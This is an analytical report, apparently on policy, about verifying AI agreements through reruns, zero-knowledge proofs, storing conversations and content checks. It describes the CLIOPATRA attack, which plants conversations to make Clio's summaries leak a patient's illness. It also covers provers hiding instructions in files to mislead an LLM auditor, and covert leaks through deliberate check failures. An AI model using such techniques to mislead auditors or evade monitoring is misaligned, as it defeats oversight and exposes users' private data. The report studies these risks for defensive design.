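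Exact matching also makes it harder to slip an unreported request into a batch, since changing the batch size usually changes the last digits of the results. But batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and for prompts above about 4,000 tokens the batch size made no difference. The check also fails if the work is rerun on another type of chip, because the difference between chips hides the effect of the batch size.

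Cankaya suggests requiring companies to use software whose results change with the batch size, but some developers are moving in the opposite direction. DeepSeek's V4 software gives the same result for any batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed, while an earlier approach reduced speed by about 20%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, which fixes the order of addition and gets identical results from a model's linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Such software makes honest work easier to repeat, but it also makes it harder to notice hidden batch members.

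So far, the emulator does not cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from other makers. Training is harder to reproduce because its backward pass often uses atomic additions, though developers can choose software that avoids them.

### The bill for one data centre

Suppose a hypothetical data centre has 10,000 H100s that answer a billion requests a day, all costing about the same to serve. The verifier can rerun some requests on the same type of chip or ask for proofs. With FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, a proof costs 72 to 94 times as much as serving the request.

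| Requests checked each day | Smallest violation caught 95% of the time | Extra H100s for reruns | Extra H100s for proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 1 million false replies a day | Less than 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 million (one in 1,000) | About 3,000 false replies a day | 10 (0.1%) | 720 to 940 (7.2–9.4%) |
| All | A single false reply | 10,000 (100%) | 720,000 to 940,000 |

The range of 72 to 94 times may overstate the overhead of proofs because the baseline counted only the time spent reading text. Help Net Security describes that baseline as vLLM running the same model in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. If half of a service's tokens were replies, and each took four times as much GPU time to write as a prompt token takes to read, the average token would take 2.5 times as much GPU time as a prompt token. Proving one request in 1,000 would then add about 3–4% to the service's GPU time.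 Solberg's figure of 41 to 50 times for Sable uses a different baseline, Sable's own software for running the integer model, so it doesn't show that Sable has lower overhead than FlashProve.

Proofs also have some smaller overheads. At a million proofs a day, the company would have to repeat FlashProve's 39-minute commitment to the weights about every 16 days. The verifier would receive about 19 terabytes of proofs a day and need roughly 240 processor threads running continuously to check them.

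Reruns could also take more than the estimated 0.1%. MIRI's sealed room has three clusters that each repeat the work, which would raise the figure to 0.3%, and the room also needs guards and equipment. Cankaya expects emulation to take at least ten times as much computing as an ordinary rerun. The server processor used in the estimate performs about 27 trillion operations a second, compared with 1,000 trillion for the H100. Emulating one request in 1,000 could therefore take about 3,700 of these processors, which wouldn't be clearly cheaper than proofs.

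Emulation is more practical for a fixed daily sample. Cankaya calculates that rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three large server processors, or at least 30 with emulation. If a company falsified 0.1% of its records, that sample would have about a 96% chance of catching it.

However, the 96% figure assumes that the 3,200 requests are drawn independently, while the estimate draws them as 50 whole batches of 64. A cheater could put all its false replies in one batch out of every 1,000, and checking 50 batches would then catch it only about 5% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 3,000 batches, or 60 times the work. An emulator could probably avoid this problem by drawing requests from different batches and recalculating only those, using the original batch size to get the rounding right.

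Proofs can also use sampling within a single answer. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose replacing full proofs with a lightweight sampling method. In one test in *Seal, Then Sample*, the prover committed to 163 pieces of a computation and proved five. Checking five random pieces would catch a prover that faked half the pieces about 97% of the time, but one that faked a single piece only 3% of the time. Committing and proving took 21 minutes. Producing the integer calculation to be proved took another 13.5 hours, and sampling did not reduce that time.

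### A sealed room or a more expensive proof

Advocates of proofs accept the extra computing because the prover never has to put its secrets into a machine that the verifier supplied. If the sealed room leaked, a rival could copy the model, and saving on chips would not make up for that. But the verifier needs the user's question and the model's answer to check a FlashProve proof, so a proof system that replaced the sealed room would also have to hide the conversations.

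Advocates of re-execution accept the sealed room because re-execution can check the model that customers actually used, on full-length requests and with its ordinary arithmetic. Cankaya cites usage data in which the average request had about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 reply tokens. FlashProve, by contrast, goes up to only 1,024 tokens in total, and its proofs cover an integer version of the model.

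Proving one answer in 1,000 already meets Cankaya's target of adding less than 10% to costs, but barely. To reach the preferred 1% at the same rate, a proof would have to cost less than ten times as much as serving the answer, so proof costs would need to fall seven- to ninefold. That is plausible given how much faster FlashProve is than earlier systems. Proving every answer for less than 10% is much further off, because each proof would have to cost less than a tenth as much as serving the answer.

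Using proofs to check a sample of 3,000 requests a day would take two or three extra H100s, which is too small a cost to decide between proofs and a sealed room. The stronger reasons to prefer a sealed room today are that proofs handle only short texts, rely on integer arithmetic and leave the conversations visible. If proofs could handle ordinary conversations without revealing them, at about ten times the cost of serving, most developers would probably prefer them to a room containing a rival's computers.

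States could start collecting evidence without waiting for that. Both methods sample records that the prover has already committed to, and according to MIRI's draft, forged records might later be tested with a zero-knowledge proof. A company could therefore allow reruns now and provide zero-knowledge proofs for some of the same records later, but it would have to keep its customers' conversations until then.

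## Checking how models are used without people reading conversations

An agreement might restrict which models a company runs or what people do with them. A verifier can check the first kind of rule without anyone understanding the conversations, because a rerun in the sealed room only tests whether an approved model gives the recorded reply.

Suppose the agreement also forbids helping anyone make a virus more dangerous. To decide whether a reply broke that rule, a person or a machine has to read it and judge what it means. MIRI's draft gives examples of forbidden uses, including covert influence campaigns, fraud and help with biological weapons. It treats secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch.

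Even the full text of a conversation may not show whether the user intends harm, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist could ask the same question about how a virus enters human cells and get the same answer.

### Keeping conversations long enough to check them

Reruns and content checks both need the original prompt, which nobody can recover from a hash. But stored conversations can leak, and the law or a contract may require the company to delete them. Baker and colleagues note that some leading AI companies let customers choose "zero data retention". Storage itself would add little cost, which they estimate at around 0.01% of the cost of processing the same data with a large model.

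A US court case has already produced this conflict. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order overrode that practice for ordinary users, who were not parties to the case. It didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI didn't store their chats. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

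That order lasted about four months, whereas an AI agreement might need records for decades. The agreement would also have to deal with the zero-retention customers, because a company could hide forbidden work among their conversations if those remained exempt.

European law may also require a company to erase records that a check needs. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with an exception for data that EU or member state law requires a company to keep. As with the rules on purpose, a treaty between the United States and China wouldn't create that exception by itself. If the agreement let a company answer a challenge by saying that the user had asked it to erase the record, the company could get accomplices to request the erasure of anything incriminating. If the agreement didn't accept that answer, an honest company could fail a check because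 it had obeyed the law.

Baker and colleagues list five ways to make storage less risky, which companies could combine:

| Option | What it does for users | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let customers with little data simply state that their use complied | The company can delete their conversations at once | They may not notice that a smaller model than declared answered them |
| Let customers keep their own records | The company needs no copy | A customer may lose the records or refuse to produce them |
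| Keep records briefly, perhaps for days | Deletion comes only slightly late | Nobody can return to old records when a new suspicion arises |
| Encrypt records and keep them in the customer's own country | Leaks and foreign access become less likely | The verifier depends on that country to let the records be checked |
| Keep only a random sample | The company can delete nearly everything | The prover may try to influence which records the verifier picks |

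The second option would suit a hospital with its own IT department much better than a woman who doesn't want her husband to find her conversations on her phone. The fourth option makes storage safer but doesn't satisfy a user who asked for deletion.

Sampling would protect the most people. Suppose a data centre answers a billion requests a day and gives the verifier a hash of each. The next morning, the verifier picks 3,000 hashes at random, and the company deletes all the other records. After a month, the company would hold 90,000 conversations instead of 30 billion. Baker and colleagues warn that a company that learns the selection while still answering requests could adjust its work in response, for example by producing duplicates until the verifier picks one the company likes. This should not be possible if the verifier picks only after the day's hashes are complete.

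However, MIRI's draft relies on searching old records with newer software, so that a cheater has to worry about detection methods that don't exist yet. Deleting all but a sample would leave much less to search. The company could keep the 90,000 sampled conversations for longer, which would preserve some of the deterrent, but if a whistleblower came forward six months later, the relevant records would probably be gone.

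### Clio and the summaries that staff see

AI models already process users' conversations on a large scale. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without staff reading the conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts. A second model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. Staff might learn, for example, that many people want help with job applications without seeing anyone's application.

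The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at that price a billion would cost about $488,000.

According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and reports only broad patterns. But Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who break its rules, and then it turns off two of the four privacy measures, the minimum group size and the final check. A small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts and read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. In one case they found a network of automated accounts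 producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so checking conversations one at a time would probably have missed the network.

An agreement on use would need something closer to this second version, because a verifier can't act on a violation without knowing who committed it. Clio would also be poor at finding rare violations. Tamkin and colleagues say it can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also don't punish anyone automatically based on its results.

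Anthropic also used Clio to check its other misuse detectors for mistakes. The detectors had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Mistakes like these would be much more serious if a foreign government received the alerts.

Clio's summaries can also leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of the system on their own computers. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and some symptoms, and planted conversations that caused the models to include the patient's illness in a summary.

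The attack's headline success rate of up to 65% matches the results for Alibaba's Qwen models. Claude models resisted the attack better. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it extracted the illness from 26% of the target conversations in a collection of about 1,000, 8% in one of 10,000, and 2% in one of 100,000. Clio normally handles far larger collections, so the risk to any one user may be small. But even at 100,000, the attacker was right every time it gave an answer. Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed an illness, and gave more than half of them its top privacy score.

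Annamalai and colleagues also tested URANIA, a similar system that adds random noise to limit how much any one conversation can affect the results. With Claude models and the stronger of two privacy settings, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise also made the summaries less useful.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It has since run a pilot, described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, in which three research institutions ran their own studies through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic reported that the testers it hired for a privacy audit couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider that an outside researcher, or someone they know, could plant conversations to expose a particular person. A foreign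 verifier would be in a similar position, because it would know what the system was searching for and its agents could open ordinary accounts.

### A reader with four possible answers

A summary can leak private information because it contains free text. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes having a language model inside a TEE examine the prover's private files and answer the verifier's questions without free text. A simple filter lets the model return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and the verifier never sees its reasons.

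Each answer has four possibilities, so it reveals at most two bits. A session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, about as much as ten characters of text. That is far too little to copy a model, but the parties would have to limit the number of sessions, because seven sessions of yes-or-no answers, at one bit each, would be enough to work out a 256-bit encryption key.

Counting bits is a much weaker protection for conversations, because one bit can answer a question like "Did this user ask about an abortion?" Who approves the questions matters more here than how many are asked.

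Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, but hasn't tested it on conversations. The system answered five questions about each paper's code. The first two were whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered "no" to these all 42 times. The other three questions were more subjective, such as whether the code was good enough for public release. Supplying the wrong paper shouldn't have affected those answers much, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron describes this as less than 20%, which is true only if the total includes the 42 answers to the first two questions.

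Most of the changed answers seemed to be borderline cases, but even these would be a problem in MIRI's sealed room, where a disagreement between the computers starts an investigation. The computers would agree more often if both sides used the same model with the same settings, but then a trick that fooled one computer would fool the others.

The test also didn't show that the system keeps files secret. Rowstron simulated the TEE and used Gemini 3 Pro, which runs on Google's computers, so Google received parts of the files. A smaller model could run entirely inside the TEE, but it would probably make more mistakes.

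A prover could try to mislead the reader by hiding instructions in the files, such as telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text out without making the audit worse, because the reader has to see the files. Instead, the system is designed so that hidden instructions leave evidence. The prover commits to every file before the audit begins, and both the prover and the reader sign a running record of what the reader has seen. But only the prover can decrypt the detailed record, and although a court could order a company to hand it over, a state could refuse.

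As another defence, Bicakci's design for grant applications uses software to remove invisible characters, look for sentences that resemble commands to the model, and report what it finds to the auditor. The check for commands would be harder to use on chatbot conversations, since most of what users type is commands to a model.

False alarms would be a problem here too, even if nobody tried to fool the reader. Suppose only ten conversations in a million broke the rule. If a reader caught nine of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 innocent conversations, more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. Somebody would then have to read the flagged conversations, or the verifier would have to treat many innocent users as suspects.

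### Services whose operators can't read the prompts

Some companies are building services that would make all of this reading impossible. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly listed software can open it. The servers delete the request after replying, and Apple designed them so that its staff can't look inside. According to Bicakci, Microsoft runs an Azure service that keeps the model inside a TEE and publishes which versions of the model and software it has approved. Anthropic has published a similar approach that also keeps prompts private.

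Such a service can still use attestation to show which model it runs. That may be enough for a domestic regulator that trusts the chipmaker, but the company has no readable record to produce if a verifier challenges it later. If the request stays encrypted from the user's device to the chip, a network tap can hash only the encrypted version. Once the server deletes its key, nobody can rerun the request or check what it was for.

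Allowing unlimited private services would therefore help cheaters hide, but banning them would deprive everyone else of the strongest protection available. As a compromise, Plan A proposes a worldwide cap on services that store nothing, with the governments deciding how much private use to allow.

The program that reads conversations could also run inside the TEE with the model. It could check each conversation as it happened, report only the number of violations, and then let the server delete everything. The attestation could show users which checks the server ran. This would work reasonably well inside one country, but rival countries would again have to trust the same chip. Users would also lose the assurance that nothing was checking what they wrote.

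*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a different arrangement for AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. An outside service rates the risk of an action from encrypted data, without seeing the user's task. The user's own system then decrypts the rating and decides whether to go ahead. This could protect users from an agent's mistakes, but it wouldn't help a verifier catch a user who wanted the agent to break the rules, because that user controls the decision.

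### Who decides what the machine looks for

The argument for content checks is that rules on use mean little without them. A government could get its model approved and then use it to plan cyberattacks, and every rerun would still match. Limits on training don't solve this problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model can become more capable after training if it is given more time on each problem or access to tools, while existing legal thresholds count only training. Companies already analyze conversations for their own purposes, using tools such as Clio, so an agreement might seem to change only who receives the results.

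Opponents can reply that this change matters most, because a government can imprison users, whereas a company can close their accounts. Under MIRI's draft, the states could change what the sealed room searches for without new hardware, which the draft considers an advantage. A government could use this flexibility to expand the search from biological weapons to criticism of its leaders. Ansari notes that checking each request affects privacy more directly than checking each training run, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

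Content checks may also fail against the states they are meant for. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern the use of models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state could keep forbidden work out of the records or disguise it as innocent work, while ordinary users would still have their conversations checked. Content checks are therefore easier to justify for companies and their customers than for governments, although governments would sign the agreement.

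The states could limit the damage by keeping the list of forbidden uses very short. A rule against helping to make biological weapons is fairly specific, whereas a rule against "harmful influence" could cover ordinary political argument. They could also check only for violations that involve thousands of requests, which sampling can detect without anyone having to identify a person from a single conversation.

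The agreement could require both sides to approve every search. MIRI's draft describes simple hardware that could be set to run a program only if both the prover and the verifier had signed it. This would stop China from searching American conversations for trade secrets, but it wouldn't protect users if the two governments agreed to search for dissidents. To guard against that, the agreement could also require a signature from an independent body and make the list of searches public. Publishing a plain description of each search would give cheaters much less help in evading it than publishing the exact software.

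Deletion dates would need enforcement too, because the company holds the records and its government may want to keep them. The company could encrypt each day's records with a separate key and destroy the key on the agreed date. Inspectors could watch the destruction, though they couldn't be sure nobody had made a copy. Keeping fewer conversations is more reliable. Checking a rule about which models may run requires far fewer conversations than checking a rule about what people may ask.

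## What a verifier could still learn about a model

Keeping fewer conversations protects users but does little to protect the developer's main secret, the model. A check that works as intended can still reveal something about the model, even if only that it passed. One such disclosure may be harmless, but a verifier that runs thousands of checks a day for years can combine what they reveal.

### How repeated proofs expose the weights

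Each proof from Sable, Solberg's system, shows the verifier a few random entries from the lists of weights that the prover lengthened with an error-correcting code.

Suppose a list contains only two weights, 2 and 3. The code treats them as the line 2 + 3*X* and calculates its height at *X* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives 5, 8, 11 and 14. A verifier who sees only the 8 can't tell whether the weights are 2 and 3, 4 and 2, or 6 and 1. If the next proof reveals the 14, only one line fits both values, and the verifier can work out both weights.

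Sable's lists are much longer but leak in the same way. A list of 8.4 million weights becomes 16.8 million entries, and any half of those are enough to calculate the weights. Each proof opens 612 entries of every list. Allowing for entries that come up more than once, Solberg estimates that a verifier would have half of them after about 19,000 proofs. At 3,000 proofs a day, it would have the whole model in less than a week.

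This is harmless for the open-weight models that Sable is meant for. To protect a secret model, the prover could mix random numbers into each list. In the example, it could choose a random *r* and use 2 + 3*X* + *rX*². If *r* is 7, the entry at *X* = 2 is 36, which reveals nothing about the weights, because any two weights would give 36 for some value of *r*. But one random number hides only one entry. A second opened entry would narrow down the weights, and a third would reveal them.

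The prover has to hide its other messages too. In the earlier sumcheck example, the prover ended by revealing the number 13. If the four weights are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, that number tells the verifier that

2*a* − 4*b* − 3*c* + 6*d* = 13.

Four different equations like this would usually be enough to find all four weights.

A commitment that contains a fixed supply of random numbers can be used only a limited number of times. FlashProve's limit of about 16 million requests corresponds to 688,127 batches of 24, the maximum that Solberg gives. A company that proved its requests one at a time would presumably use up the supply after only 688,127 requests.

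The next commitment would use new random numbers and look unrelated to the old one, so an institute that tested the model in March would need evidence that the weights hadn't changed. It could get that evidence from a sealed room or from another zero-knowledge proof.

Song's FlashProve-Next is meant to remove the limit by having the prover give a zero-knowledge proof that the entries it used match the commitment, without showing the verifier any of them. Song claims that one commitment can then serve an unlimited number of proofs, because the verifier learns only that the entries match. The idea is plausible, but the zero-knowledge argument for the fastest version is still unfinished.

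### Why a proof usually reveals the architecture

To check a proof, the verifier has to know which equations the prover claims to satisfy. Those equations follow the model's architecture, so standard systems make its layer count and sizes public, as MIRI's draft explains. The form of the proof also reveals some of this. Longer lists need more rounds of sumcheck, so the number of rounds shows roughly how long each list is.

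Qwen2.5-32B, one of the open-weight models that Solberg tested, has 64 layers with a width of 5,120, rising to 27,648 inside part of each layer. Its attention mechanism has 40 query heads and eight key-value heads, and its vocabulary has 152,064 tokens. Anyone can work out from these numbers that the model has about 33 billion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a training run of 10^25 operations on such a model would use about 50 trillion tokens.

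A rival might already have guessed most of this, since Fist and colleagues think leading companies probably understand the industry's general technical metrics. Disclosure would do more harm to a developer that had found a better way to arrange the layers, because a rival could copy the arrangement without stealing any weights. A verifier checking a compute threshold needs some evidence of the model's size, so the developer could keep the size secret only if the proof itself showed that the number of operations was below the limit.

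According to MIRI's draft, Guo, Qu, Guo and Zhang designed zero-knowledge proofs that hide a model's architecture. The prover commits to the architecture instead of publishing it, and the verifier learns only the model's approximate scale. But the method is for convolutional networks, which are often used to recognise images, and doesn't show that anyone can do the same for a large language model at a reasonable cost.

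Song aims to hide a language model's depth, width and any mixture-of-experts structure, disclosing only upper limits on size. The current version still fixes the model's rough dimensions and leaves full hiding for later. One way to hide them is to pad every model to the same public maximum, but proving a 64-layer model padded to 100 layers would take about 56% more work. A sealed room has an advantage here because it can release a verdict without disclosing the architecture, even though the verifier's computers inside have access to it.

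### Messages in failed checks

A verifier could learn secrets from whether a verdict arrives. China's computers in the sealed room can read the weights, and their designers could have hidden a program that disagrees with the other computers whenever the next bit of a secret is 1. The room releases nothing when the computers disagree, so officials in Beijing could record a 1 for each missing verdict and a 0 for each one that arrives. MIRI's draft would limit faults for this reason, and it counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit.

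A limit that counts each fault as one bit would let too much information through, because the choice of which check to fail also carries information. Suppose China makes 3,000 checks a day and receives a separate verdict on each. If its computers fail exactly one, it could be any of the 3,000, so the choice can convey 11.5 bits. Three failures can be arranged in about 4.5 billion ways, enough to convey 32 bits.

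The room could reduce this by releasing one combined verdict for the whole day's sample. That verdict would carry at most one bit a day, and it would carry that much only if it failed on about half the days, which the company would notice. The table compares the two arrangements.

| Secret | Size | One combined verdict a day | 3,000 verdicts a day, three faults allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers, up to 127 | 7 bits | 7 days | Less than a day |
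| Encryption key | 256 bits | 256 days | 8 days |
| Description of a training method, 300 characters | 2,400 bits | 6.6 years | 75 days |
| Model with 400 billion weights at 4 bits each | 1.6 trillion bits | 4.4 billion years | 137 million years |

Faults are therefore useless for copying a large model, though they could leak a training method if the room held the training code. A leaked key is dangerous because it could unlock weights that a thief had already copied in encrypted form. MIRI's rule that confidential data must not leave the building, even when encrypted, would make a leaked key much less useful. The company could also decrypt its records before they entered the room, so the computers inside would never hold the key.

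The model's ordinary replies could carry out much more data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explain that Anthropic caps outgoing data because weights are very large and text is small, so the cap makes stealing the weights slow. But they estimate that inference servers now produce around a terabyte of tokens a day, about five times the size of the model in the table. A verifier's computers in a sealed room couldn't leak weights this way, because they don't write the replies.

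A missing proof can also reveal information about the model. If certain numbers inside Sable's integer model go out of range, the result is undefined and an honest prover has to stop. Solberg found no such case in about 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences chosen to cause problems. However, without a special rule for very small values, seven tokens would have caused a failure at the start of a text in Qwen3-32B, and two in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the two models were secret, a verifier could have used those tokens to tell them apart.

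Song argues that if numerical failures depend on a model's hidden values, even a tiny failure rate lets a verifier distinguish models after enough requests. FlashProve-Next aims for at most about one failure per million replies. At a million proofs a day, that would still allow about one failure a day, so the company would have to make sure the timing and cause of each failure revealed nothing about the model.

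### What traffic reveals about the business

Even when each hash covers a fixed group of packets instead of one request, the verifier can see how much data passes through. If the number of hashes doubles in the week after a new model comes out, the model is probably selling well. Labels in the company's manifest would make the verifier's estimate more precise. The company could send meaningless data at quiet times to keep the total constant, but it would then also have to store or reproduce that data.

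Records of individual requests would reveal more. A commenter on *ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal for paying for AI services anonymously, notes that a server can measure the length of the reply, the total time, and the delay before the first token, which depends partly on the length of the prompt. Many services also use a small "draft" model to predict the large model's next words, and the share of correct predictions varies with the subject. The commenter says simple software could sort these patterns into groups after enough requests.

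A verifier with the same measurements might learn that a company's customers had moved from casual chat to programming. MIRI's design would make this difficult, because its hashes don't correspond to individual requests and the company's relay sends them on its own schedule.

Chip certificates could reveal a developer's research schedule. Suppose the hourly certificates of 1,000 H100s change from "inference" to "training" on 1 March and back on 9 June. The verifier learns that the run lasted 100 days and used at most about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the agreed threshold of 10^25. It also learns roughly when to expect the next model. One certificate covering the whole period could confirm compliance without giving the dates.

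### Whether better analysis brings the trade-off back

A War on the Rocks article argues that better AI will make it easier to detect violations and to uncover unrelated secrets. Software that can find a forbidden training run in a mass of records can also find patterns that have nothing to do with compliance. A verifier can combine the records with satellite images, power use, hiring and research publications, or store them until it has better software. The company therefore has to worry about what future systems could infer from data that looks harmless today.

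According to the article, these problems are likely to reinforce one another. If a state limits what it discloses, its rival is less sure that it is complying, and the agreement's opponents in the rival state can use that doubt to demand more access. Better algorithms could add to the pressure because they let a permitted training run produce a more capable model. Each state might then start asking about the other's algorithms, which are among the secrets states most want to protect.

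This is a strong argument against handing over raw measurements or long series of detailed reports, but a much weaker one against schemes with a fixed output. If a sealed room gives one yes-or-no answer about a month's work, that answer carries at most one bit, and no future software can extract more from it. The software inside the room can get better at finding violations without the answer revealing any more. A zero-knowledge proof has a similar advantage, as long as nobody breaks the cryptography that hides the weights in stored proofs.

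But a verifier that gets only short answers could still choose what to ask. Suppose it may ask whether a run used fewer than 10^25 operations, and later repeats the question with limits it chooses. By halving the range each time, it could find the total to within about 10^22 operations in ten of these questions. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree in advance on the questions as well as the length of the answers.

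Checking some rules reveals a technical secret even when the verifier gets only a short answer. MIRI's list of possible rules includes a ban on frontier models that reason in a form people can't read. If an American model passes that check, China learns that its developer isn't relying on that technique. No sealed room or proof can prevent this, because this is the information the verifier asked for.

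Fixed outputs can therefore protect whatever the parties choose not to ask about, but the parties still have to decide what that is. The number of questions would be a political choice, like the number of inspections in the 1963 test-ban talks. If both sides had to approve any new question, the verifier could not expand the list alone, though a crisis could still create pressure to add to it.

The trade-off is hardest to avoid after a failed check. A company that wants to show that faulty memory caused a mismatch may have to let investigators examine the record. A verifier could therefore deliberately cause a fault to trigger an investigation, which might reveal far more than the fault itself. The parties could reduce this incentive by having the third party examine the record first and agreeing in advance on what it may tell the verifier.
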